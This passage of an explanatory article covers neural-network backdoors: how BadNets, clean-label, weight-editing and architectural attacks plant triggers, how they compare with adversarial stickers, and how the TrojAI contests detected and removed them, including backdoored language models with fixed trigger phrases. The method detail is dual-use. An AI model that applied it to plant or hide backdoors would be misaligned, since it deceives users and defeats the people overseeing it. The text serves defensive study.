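# Backdoors in trained neural networks, and whether an attack needs one

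## What a backdoor is, and how one was trained into a traffic-sign classifier

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour, deliberately put there by someone, that occurs only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. Many papers call this a "trojan". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack with an example in which an attacker puts a small sticker on a stop sign and the software behind a car's camera reads the sign as a speed limit.

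A sticker might make a car's classifier misread a stop sign. Inspecting the classifier for tampering protects the car only if such attacks always or usually require tampering. If they don't, defenders can correctly certify the classifier as untouched and the car may still drive through the junction without stopping.

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. When the classifier is a neural network, its answers depend on its weights, which are numbers, often millions of them, that control how strongly each part of the computation affects the next. Developers normally find the weights by training the network on a set of images, each with the correct label attached. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from those labels, and the gradient of the loss gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight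 increased slightly. The training program uses the gradient to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network can learn any pattern in the training set that lowers the loss, without anyone writing it down as a rule. It can learn that red octagons mean stop, and it can also learn a pattern that an attacker has added.

### Two conditions

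Write f for the model, so that f(x) is the label it gives to an image x, and y for the true label. Let g be the trigger function, which takes an image and returns the same image with the trigger added, for instance with a yellow square pasted onto it. Let y_t be the target label, the answer the attacker wants. A backdoored model then meets two conditions:

- Its clean accuracy, Pr[f(x) = y] over ordinary images, is about as high as that of an honestly trained model.
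- Its attack success rate, Pr[f(g(x)) = y_t | y ≠ y_t], is high.

The second formula follows *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). It leaves out images that already belong to the target class, since a model that ignored the trigger would still classify those as y_t. Some attackers accept any wrong answer. In that case there is no y_t, and success is measured by how much the trigger lowers accuracy.

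A backdoor is hard to notice because the model remains accurate on clean images. A buyer who tests it on ordinary images sees normal accuracy and has no reason to test it on images with a yellow square. In ordinary usage, a backdoor is planted, meaning that someone acted to make both conditions true. But the conditions can hold regardless of who made the model or what they intended, which matters because researchers have also found triggers for models that nobody tampered with.

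### BadNets

Training a large network took weeks on many graphics processors, so people paid others to do it. Gu and colleagues at New York University started from this practice. The user sends a trainer the training data and the architecture, meaning the plan of layers and connections, and gets back a set of weights. The user then measures the model's accuracy on images held back for testing, and accepts the model if the accuracy is high enough. A malicious trainer can do anything during training, but cannot see the held-back images or change the architecture.

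Without that last restriction, the attacker would add a second network to detect the trigger and a switch to override the answer when it appears. Gu and colleagues asked whether the user's own network could be trained to do all of this with its existing architecture.

The researchers first tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They used a small convolutional network, which slides many small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. Trained on clean data, the network reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there, chosen after checking that this corner is dark in every ordinary image. In a step called data poisoning, they copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels to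 whatever the attacker wanted, and added them to the training set. They then trained the network as usual, except that they adjusted the step size and batch size in runs that did not converge.

The attack used two relabelling schemes. The first relabelled one digit as another, for each of the 90 possible pairs. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the unpoisoned network, and in some runs it fell slightly. When the trigger pixel was lit, the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of images. The second scheme relabelled every digit as its successor. This is harder because the network has to recognise the digit and then shift the answer, but it still gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images. Poisoned copies amounting to 10% of the training data were enough for the attack to work.

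Ordinary training is enough to produce the backdoor. Suppose a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square on it is labelled "speed limit". Training on clean stop signs keeps everything in the picture except the square associated with "stop", so the network at first gets the poisoned picture badly wrong. Turner and colleagues point out that, with the usual loss functions, examples the model gets wrong contribute more to the gradient. The poisoned pictures therefore affect the weights out of proportion to their number. The easiest way to reduce their loss is to strengthen whatever in the network responds to the square. The square looks much the same in every poisoned picture, always comes with the same label, and occurs nowhere else, so a detector for it adds almost no loss on clean images.

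The traffic-sign experiment used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes regions of a photograph that might contain a sign and then classifies each region. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 photographs of American signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. To poison an image, they pasted a trigger onto the sign, scaled in proportion to the sign, and relabelled stop signs as speed-limit signs.

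| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three networks would probably pass a buyer's test based on average accuracy. But the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points on real speed-limit signs, as the middle column shows. A buyer who had a network without a backdoor for comparison would have noticed the drop at once, but would not have needed the trainer in the first place.

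A sticker can lower a classifier's accuracy even without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues measured this effect in a second version of the attack, where the yellow square was meant to produce any wrong label. When they pasted the square onto signs shown to the honest network, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy on such images was 1.3%. The honest network lost eight points because the square covered part of each sign, and the backdoor accounts for the difference between 82.0% and 1.3%.

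The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the attack can work on a real object as well as on edited images, but one photograph of one sign can't show how often it would succeed.

Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit network that responded to the trigger and apparently did little else. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer had three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The researchers found these groups by comparing average activity on images with and without the trigger, which only someone who already knows the trigger can do.

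Those neurons explain the result of the last experiment, on transfer learning. A user downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the later, fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted network got 74.9% of clean Swedish signs right, slightly better than the 72.7% for a network adapted from a clean American one. With the trigger present it got 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network. Gu and colleagues then repeated the experiment after multiplying the weights feeding the trigger neurons in the American network by 20. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean ones also fell, to 68.3%. The 25% loss of accuracy reported in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version.

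The backdoor survived in a reduced form. The attacker could still make the Swedish network give more wrong answers, but could no longer choose which wrong answer it gave. The test conditions also favored the attacker, because the user left the layers containing the trigger neurons unchanged.

### Other ways of planting one

Turner and colleagues considered a weaker attacker than a malicious trainer, one who can only add examples to somebody else's training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they found that the BadNets method worked with only 75 mislabelled images, or 0.15% of the set. But these images are visibly mislabelled. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by how implausible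 each label looked. The 300 least plausible included more than 20 of the poisoned images, and anyone who inspected them would be suspicious of a frog labelled "airplane".

An attacker can keep every label correct by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, but the attack then rarely works. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class in ten. If a picture labelled "bird" shows a bird with a trigger in the corner, the network can classify it from the bird alone. Using the trigger would reduce the loss very little, so there is little gradient to strengthen a trigger detector. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder for the network to classify, while keeping them recognisable to people. Before adding the trigger, they altered each image slightly, either by blending it towards another class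 with a generative model or by computing a small change that raises the loss of a separate classifier. With 75 images altered by the second method, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes, and accuracy on clean images did not fall.

To check this explanation, they tracked the loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed. It stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify those images correctly. The blended images worked less well than the computed ones. A suggested reason is that blending leaves a blurry picture with few features, so the network can learn to use the trigger only when it has little else to go on. A computed change adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger even when other features contradict it, which is what the attacker will need later. Adding random noise before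 the trigger gave the same pattern, with a little noise helping the attack and a lot spoiling it.

An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without changing the training data. In 2022 Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, took finished models and hand-built a path from the trigger to the target label. They looked for neurons that they could silence without losing accuracy, and kept the ones that already responded somewhat differently to images with and without the trigger. They increased the weights feeding those neurons until the two responses barely overlapped, then strengthened the connections from them to the target label's output. In convolutional layers they replaced a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern. The attack needed 50 to 250 sample images and took from a few minutes to an hour. Across four datasets its success rate was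 at least 96%, and accuracy fell by about three points at most. The models evidently had plenty of room for such edits, since in one convolutional network about 90% of the individual filters could be changed with less than a 5% loss of accuracy.

Studies disagree on how long such an edit lasts. Hong and colleagues set the edited neurons to stay near zero on clean images, so that further training on clean data would barely change them. After five more rounds of that training, the attack still worked at least 88% of the time. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the attack on a classifier of German road signs and retrained it on Belgian ones, and the backdoor disappeared after a single round. Hong and colleagues retrained on the same task, while the later team used a new dataset, and this difference may fully explain the results. Either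 way, whether a backdoor made by editing weights survives depends on what the next owner does with them.

To avoid that weakness, Bober-Irizar and colleagues built their backdoor into the network's architecture. They added a connection from the raw image to a layer deep in the network, with fixed operations that amplify very bright and very dark pixels separately, average each over a three-by-three patch, and multiply the two results. On most images the product stays near zero and the layer behaves normally. When the image contains a small black-and-white checkerboard, the product becomes so large that it overwhelms the other signals in later layers. The detector has no weights of its own, so later training cannot overwrite it. To simulate a defender, they discarded all the network's weights and retrained it from scratch on photographs of faces. This removed the BadNets and handcrafted backdoors.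 With the architectural one, the checkerboard still reduced accuracy to chance, and in the examples they show, the network labelled every face as the actor Will Smith.

The attacker did not choose Will Smith as the output. Someone who plants a backdoor in the architecture cannot know which weights the victim will end up with, so they can make the answer wrong but cannot choose what it will be. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a version that targets one chosen output. The attack succeeded every time, but it needs an odd-looking final layer that a reader of the code would probably notice. Even the simpler version needs that direct path from the input to a late layer, and a defender can refuse any architecture that has one.

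### The same result without tampering

All of these attackers changed the model or its training data before anyone used the model. Four years before BadNets, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made unaltered networks give wrong answers. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r for which the network f gave f(x + r) = l. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images, which they called adversarial examples, looked the same as the originals. Many also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely separate data. Between networks with different designs or settings, the share of altered digits that still caused errors ranged from 2% to 87%.

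Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to networks' largely linear response to their inputs. If each of many thousands of pixels changes slightly in the harmful direction, the small effects add up. The phenomenon persists, and the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates that theorists are still working on why it is so common.

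An attacker has to run a new search for each adversarial example of this kind, whereas a trigger works on any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, removed much of that difference. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change v, no larger than some limit ξ, that satisfies Pr[f(x + v) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the share of images on which it may fail. To find one, they went through a set of sample images, and whenever the current v failed to change a label, they added the smallest extra change that would do so and trimmed v back to the permitted size. With v limited to 10 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, it changed the label of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A perturbation computed for one of the six still worked on 39% to 74% of images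 on another.

This perturbation is close to a trigger, and it works on models whose training no attacker interfered with, but it differs from a trigger in two ways. First, the definition only requires the label to change, and the attacker does not choose the new label. In the experiments, the wrong answers were concentrated on a few "dominant labels" that resulted from the search and that nobody had chosen. Second, the perturbation faintly covers the entire image, so it cannot be stuck on a road sign.

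Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made a classifier mistake a real stop sign for a speed limit sign by putting stickers on it. They restricted the change to a few patches, shaped to pass for graffiti, and searched for colours in those patches that would make the classifier output "Speed Limit 45". To make the attack work outdoors, they ran the search over many photographs of stop signs at once, taken from different distances and angles, with artificial changes of brightness and cropping. They also penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. Then they printed the pattern, cut it out and stuck it on the sign. They had trained the classifier themselves in the normal way, and it had 91% accuracy on its test set. It classified the altered sign as Speed Limit 45 in all the images from fixed camera positions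 up to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car driving towards it.

To answer the opening question, nobody needs to have tampered with the classifier. This physical evidence is much stronger than the single photograph of a Post-it note.

The sticker attack as tested needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights. Eykholt and colleagues left open whether it would work without that access. They also cropped each image around the sign by hand before classifying it, and with a rougher automatic crop, the rate for the chosen label fell to 70%. Finding the sign in the scene is a large part of a car camera's task, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed on this ground that the stickers worked on full detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method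 did fool one. The BadNets network was a detector from the start, so the two stop-sign experiments are not fully comparable.

The three kinds of attack differ as follows.

| | When the attacker acts | Access needed | What fixes the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Before anyone uses the model, and again to show it the trigger | The training data, the weights or the architecture, once | The attacker's choice |
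| Adversarial example | When the model is in use | The weights, or a similar enough model to practise on | A search, run afresh for each input |
| Universal perturbation | When the model is in use, after one search beforehand | The weights or a similar model, and some sample images | A search, run once for all inputs |

The last column shows the difference that mattered to Gu and colleagues. They described adversarial inputs as bugs in models that nobody had made maliciously. Commenting on an early version of the sticker attack, they noted that a backdoor lets the attacker choose the pattern freely and so make it less noticeable. The attacker can use an everyday object such as a Post-it note, whereas a search determines what the computed stickers look like, within a shape the attacker has allowed. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Hong and colleagues, on their deeper networks,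 also used an optimiser to adjust the trigger to suit the model they were editing. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were cured, because a classifier is meant to treat inputs with particular properties differently.

### Three questions to put to each case

Success rates alone are a poor way to compare these experiments, because their models, triggers and kinds of access vary so much. It is more useful to ask of each experiment whether the attacker needed a planted backdoor, what planting one added, and what a defender could have detected.

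An attacker who can read the classifier's weights does not need a backdoor to make it misclassify a stop sign, but a backdoor makes the attack considerably more convenient. The trigger can be any small object, and it works on every stop sign without further computation. The person who sticks it on does not need to know anything about the model, so that person could be someone other than the attacker, or the attacker years later.

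Gu and colleagues assumed that a buyer would check the network's accuracy on clean images, which does not reveal the backdoor. The mislabelled pictures would reveal it, but in this scenario they never leave the trainer's computer. The trigger neurons are visible to someone who already has the trigger. Anyone who downloaded a model could do one easy test, comparing the file's fingerprint (a hash) with the one its publisher had posted. Gu and colleagues went through the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular public collection, and found 22 listings with no fingerprint at all. One well-liked model had a fingerprint that did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected an innocent update. Even a matching fingerprint would have shown only that the file was the one its publisher had posted, so it could not have exposed a backdoor planted by the publisher.

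## How the TrojAI programme told backdoored models from clean ones

In February 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme to develop ways to inspect models more closely than an accuracy test or a fingerprint check does. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests in which research teams received a mix of backdoored and clean trained models and wrote software to identify the backdoored ones.

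The setting was much like the one Gu and colleagues had assumed, in which a buyer gets a finished model from somebody else. The detectors had access to every weight and often to some clean example inputs, but never to the training data.

### How the contests worked

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with partner laboratories. They trained 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them with a backdoor. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models with up to 9 billion weights.

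The testers planted most of the backdoors by data poisoning, as in BadNets. In the early image rounds, each picture showed a traffic sign pasted over a street scene. The trigger was either a coloured polygon or an Instagram-style filter that tinted the whole picture. Some polygons worked only on one class of sign, only in one position or only in one colour. To teach a model such a restriction, the testers also put the polygon on other signs and left those labels correct.

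Each round had up to three sets of models. NIST published the training set and told the teams which of its models had backdoors, but kept the test set private. Teams submitted their programs, at most about twice a day, and NIST ran them on machines with no network connection. A team that submits often enough can tune its detector to the test set from the scores alone, so NIST held back a third set, the holdout models, to check for this. The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Many later rounds had far fewer training models, because NIST wanted methods that could learn from few examples.

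For each model, a detector gave a probability p that the model had a backdoor. NIST first scored these answers by cross-entropy. With y = 1 for a backdoored model and y = 0 for a clean one, the cross-entropy for one model is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

and a detector's score is the average over all models, with lower scores being better. Answering 0.5 every time gives about 0.69, and NIST considered an early round beaten at half of that. Confident mistakes are expensive. Giving a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor costs 2.3, and giving it 99.9% costs 6.9. Teams soon learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without making them any better at finding backdoors.

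NIST therefore switched to ROC-AUC. Suppose a buyer rejects every model for which p is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also rejects more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models rejected at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher p than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. A detector can do well on this measure and badly on cross-entropy. In the image round of August 2020, a detector from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, well above chance, and a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score for always answering 0.5.

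### Searching for the trigger

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful method, especially as models grew. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) set out the version that many later methods built on, which treats a trigger as a shortcut to a label. In a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, for example, adding a small yellow square to any sign makes the model label it a speed limit. Making the model give every sign some other label should take a much larger change, because nobody trained a shortcut to it. A defender can look for the smallest change that leads to each label and suspect a backdoor if one is far smaller than the rest.

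The search takes the labels one at a time. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Adding the trigger to an image x produces

g(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a label y_t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

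ℓ(y_t, f(g(x))) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is the loss, which is high while the model f still gives answers other than y_t. In the second, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels the trigger overwrites, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The procedure resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay fixed and the gradient adjusts the mask and the pattern. Wang and colleagues varied λ during the search so that the final trigger changed the label of more than 99% of the images.

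This gives one mask size per label, and the next step is to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD). *BELT* (2023), a paper on evading such defences, writes out the resulting anomaly index as

|smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor.

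In an invented example, the search on a classifier with ten labels returns masks of 12, 55, 59, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 71 and 74 pixels. The median is 65. The sorted distances from the median are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 9, 10 and 53, and their median, the MAD, is 5.5. The index of the smallest mask is 53 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 6.5, so the test flags its label. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same mask would score only 2.8, because the outlier lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the smallest mask had been 50 pixels, the index would be 1.8 and the model would pass.

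Wang and colleagues tested this on six backdoored models that recognised digits, German traffic signs or faces, and on their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one had an index below 2. The recovered triggers often differed from the attacker's. For the digit network, whose trigger was a square of 16 pixels, the search recovered 12 pixels in the same corner. For a face-recognition model backdoored by another method, the trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, and the search found a mask of 311 in a different part of the image. The search finds a small pattern that works, and the 311-pixel mask activated many of the same neurons as the original trigger.

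Several kinds of backdoor evaded Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, it missed square triggers larger than 14 by 14. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own triggers, because each small mask stands out less when there are many of them. Finding a trigger that works on only one class of image requires a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, which for 43 labels means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Attack papers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs it with 300 search steps per class and an added penalty for ragged masks.

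TrojAI's models often had triggers restricted to one class, so the teams had to search faster. A group led from Purdue University developed K-Arm, which runs the search in short bursts. It favours labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that it never drops a label for good. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier scanners. The same group built another scanner, ODSCAN, for object detectors, because the older ones needed about 50 hours per model and NIST allowed ten minutes.

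Text models needed a different search because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by a small amount, so there is no gradient to follow. The Purdue group's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those instead. The search tends to end in a blend of many words, so PICCOLO takes the most likely ones and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. A related method, DBS, gradually forces the probabilities to concentrate on a single token. On 3,839 text models from three rounds, and on two newer attacks, PICCOLO's AUC was around 0.9.

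For large language models, the group switched from looking for the trigger to looking for the attacker's output. A backdoored model of this kind has learned to produce a fixed sentence. Given the first token (a word or part of one) of that sentence, it assigns high probability to the next ones, even without the trigger. The group's scanner, BAIT, tries tokens from the vocabulary one at a time, appending each to ordinary prompts, and flags the model if some continuation stays extremely probable throughout.

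### Reading the weights

The other main method, weight analysis, examines the model's weights without running the model on any input. Training on poisoned data changes the weights, and researchers look for signs of this in statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of each layer, histograms of the values, and the singular values of each weight matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions.

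A team at the University of California, San Diego, added up the weights for each label in a classifier's last layer and tested whether one sum stood out from the others. In most common designs, the features that these weights multiply are never negative. A bird label only has to score highest on images with bird-like features, but the target label has to score highest on any image that carries the trigger, whatever else is in it. Training therefore gives the target label an unusual surplus of positive weight.

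How much the sums and the other statistics vary in a clean model depends on its architecture and training data, so a threshold that suits one kind of model may be wrong for another. Teams therefore needed reference models, preferably hundreds of them, already labelled as clean or backdoored. They computed the statistics for each one and trained a much smaller classifier to separate the two groups. When all the models in a round came from one published network that the testers had trained further, a team could also subtract that network's weights from each model's, leaving only what the further training had changed.

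Models trained from different random starting points are harder to compare because the neurons within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the 500th weight in one network need not correspond to the 500th in another. One team addressed this by sorting the weights of each layer by size, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from an outside competition. But sorting destroyed useful information in TrojAI image classifiers that shared a starting point, and the AUC for one architecture fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

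Weight analysis worked less well on larger models when the dataset and type of trigger were held fixed. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires fairly large changes to individual weights. In a large network, many tiny changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Hong and colleagues found that most filters in a network could change without much loss of accuracy, which fits this explanation. But a larger model also yields more statistics, so the second classifier needs more reference models to avoid learning chance patterns in its training set. Reese and colleagues caution that architectures differ in how visible a backdoor is, so size may not be the only reason for the decline.

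### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC in the report for each method in a selection of rounds.

| Round | Test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | not reported |
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | not reported |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
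| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | not reported | 0.97 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | not reported |

The two object-detection rounds show how much weight analysis depends on its reference models. The first used two architectures and a single dataset, so the training models closely resembled the test models. The second mixed several datasets and architectures, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the score for trigger inversion fell by only three points. When weight analysis works, it takes very little computation. One team checked all the models in a round of malware detectors in about ten minutes.

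The perfect score on language models comes from 12 test models whose backdoors were easy to find. Each model gave a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and had been trained so heavily on both that it would complete the phrase from its first word. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" followed "mercury" with the other two words. For a later round, the testers trained models to answer the question correctly and then move into advertising a made-up product, in wording that varied. BAIT depends on a fixed sentence, so its success in April 2024 is weak evidence that it can detect backdoors like these. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem.

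NIST also examined how well the image detectors performed on models outside their training set. In the February 2021 round, a team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, because they had memorised the training set. The team's next detector did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it beat the round. Another team made many submissions but never came close to beating it. For the teams NIST examined, test scores were not much better than holdout scores, so the detectors were probably not exploiting information from repeated submissions.

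NIST ran detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on one another's models, and most did well only on models from their own round. The Perspecta team's detectors carried over better with each round, and some of its last ones did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December 2020 models. NIST could not compare image and text detectors this way, because a detector built for images will not run on a text model. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked in one domain often failed in the other, and that teams had to do considerable work to adapt it. Detectors sometimes transferred better within a single domain. A detector for game-playing agents, from the research institute SRI International, kept an AUC of 0.98 when it was applied without tuning to a second, randomised version of the game.

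Weak triggers are a problem for both methods, at least in theory. The Indiana team derived an upper limit on how far a backdoored model's task can differ from the clean one. The limit falls as the trigger works on a smaller share of inputs, so a backdoor that rarely succeeds leaves less for any inspection to find. Object detectors posed a related difficulty in practice. Some backdoors respond only to an almost exact copy of the trigger, and for these ODSCAN often recovered a pattern that worked just 50% to 70% of the time. Patches found on clean detectors can also succeed more than half the time. The success rate alone could not separate the two, so the Purdue group had to look at the model's confidence in each detected object as well.

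Half of the models in these contests had backdoors, presumably a far larger share than among the models people download. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Out of a thousand models, it would flag about a hundred clean ones and usually the backdoored one as well. That might be good enough for choosing which models to examine more closely, but not for rejecting a model or accusing its maker.

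### Removing a backdoor

To remove a backdoor while keeping the model, Wang and colleagues first tried pruning, or silencing the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. In the traffic-sign network, silencing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered accuracy by about five points. In the face-recognition model with the 3,481-pixel square, the same pruning cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender would have thought the repair largely successful, because only the recovered trigger is available for testing.

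Retraining worked better. Wang and colleagues took a sample of clean images, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on the sample for one round. The attacker's trigger then worked at most 6.7% of the time in any of the six models. Without the recovered trigger, retraining on clean images left the attack working more than 93% of the time in the four models with BadNets backdoors.

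TrojAI added contests in removal in 2024 and scored them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before,

where A is the attack success rate and C is accuracy on clean inputs. A repair scores well only if it disables the trigger and leaves the model useful. For clean models the first factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy they keep.

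On image classifiers, simple pruning of weights scored 0.52. A method from SRI scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both figures). It uses a second network to correct the model's internal activity on each input, without removing anything from the model. SRI trained this second network on 288 similar street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, a collection that a buyer would rarely have.

Repairs of language models did much worse. For these, NIST replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and after its repairs the triggers still worked 66% of the time. The published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced how often the triggers worked to 40%, but the models' MMLU scores fell to 25%,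 the score expected from guessing among four answers. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that a defender cannot be sure a repaired model is clean. Repairing a model that never had a backdoor may also reduce its accuracy without any benefit.

### The assumption about clean models

Trigger inversion relies on clean models having no small triggers. Wang and colleagues put this as an inequality. Let δ_i be the smallest change that sends all images to label i. If an attacker has planted a trigger of size |T| for label t, then

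δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every other label i.

The left half must be true, because if a trigger of 16 pixels works, the smallest working trigger cannot be larger than 16 pixels. The right half is an assumption about unattacked labels, and it can fail. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues' test flagged the backdoored label and 23 others. They argued that these false alarms were useful warnings, because the 23 labels were easier to attack than the rest.

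*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered for a class nobody had poisoned, and the trigger worked almost every time. For a classifier of small photographs, the trigger recovered for "airplane" resembled an airplane, because the model had learned what airplanes look like and the search reproduced that appearance.

TrojAI's testers made their models as accurate as they could and, within reason, resistant to adversarial examples, so that planted triggers would stand out more clearly. False alarms were still a major difficulty. The Purdue group built a filter, Ex-Ray, that discards a recovered trigger if it relies on the same features that normally distinguish the two classes. The filter improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%. The programme later studied the natural vulnerabilities that cause such false alarms in their own right.

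Without such a filter, a buyer can judge a model only by its mask sizes. If the ten masks in the invented example had come from a clean model, and the smallest had been 45 pixels instead of 12, the index would have been about 2.5, and the test would have reported a backdoor that nobody had planted.

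## Triggers found in 54 models that nobody had tampered with

A scanner that finds a small trigger in a clean model raises a false alarm about tampering, but an attacker could still use the trigger. *EX-RAY* (2021), which describes the Purdue group's filter, reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked whether attackers need to plant backdoors at all. The team, several of whom had worked on the Purdue group's scanners, searched 54 published models from trusted sources for triggers similar to those other researchers had planted. They found at least one in every model.

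### From a faint pattern to a toaster sticker

Two earlier attacks had come close to this. The universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the label of most images, but it covered the whole image and the attacker did not choose the new label. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, removed both limits by no longer trying to hide the change. Their search could replace every pixel inside a small region. Write A(p, x, l, t) for the image x with a patch p pasted in at location l, after a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of scale. The search looks for the patch that maximises

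E[log Pr(y_t | A(p, x, l, t))],

which is the average log-probability that the model gives to the target label y_t over many images, locations and transformations. The patch has to work across all of these, so it also tends to work in scenes the attacker has never seen.

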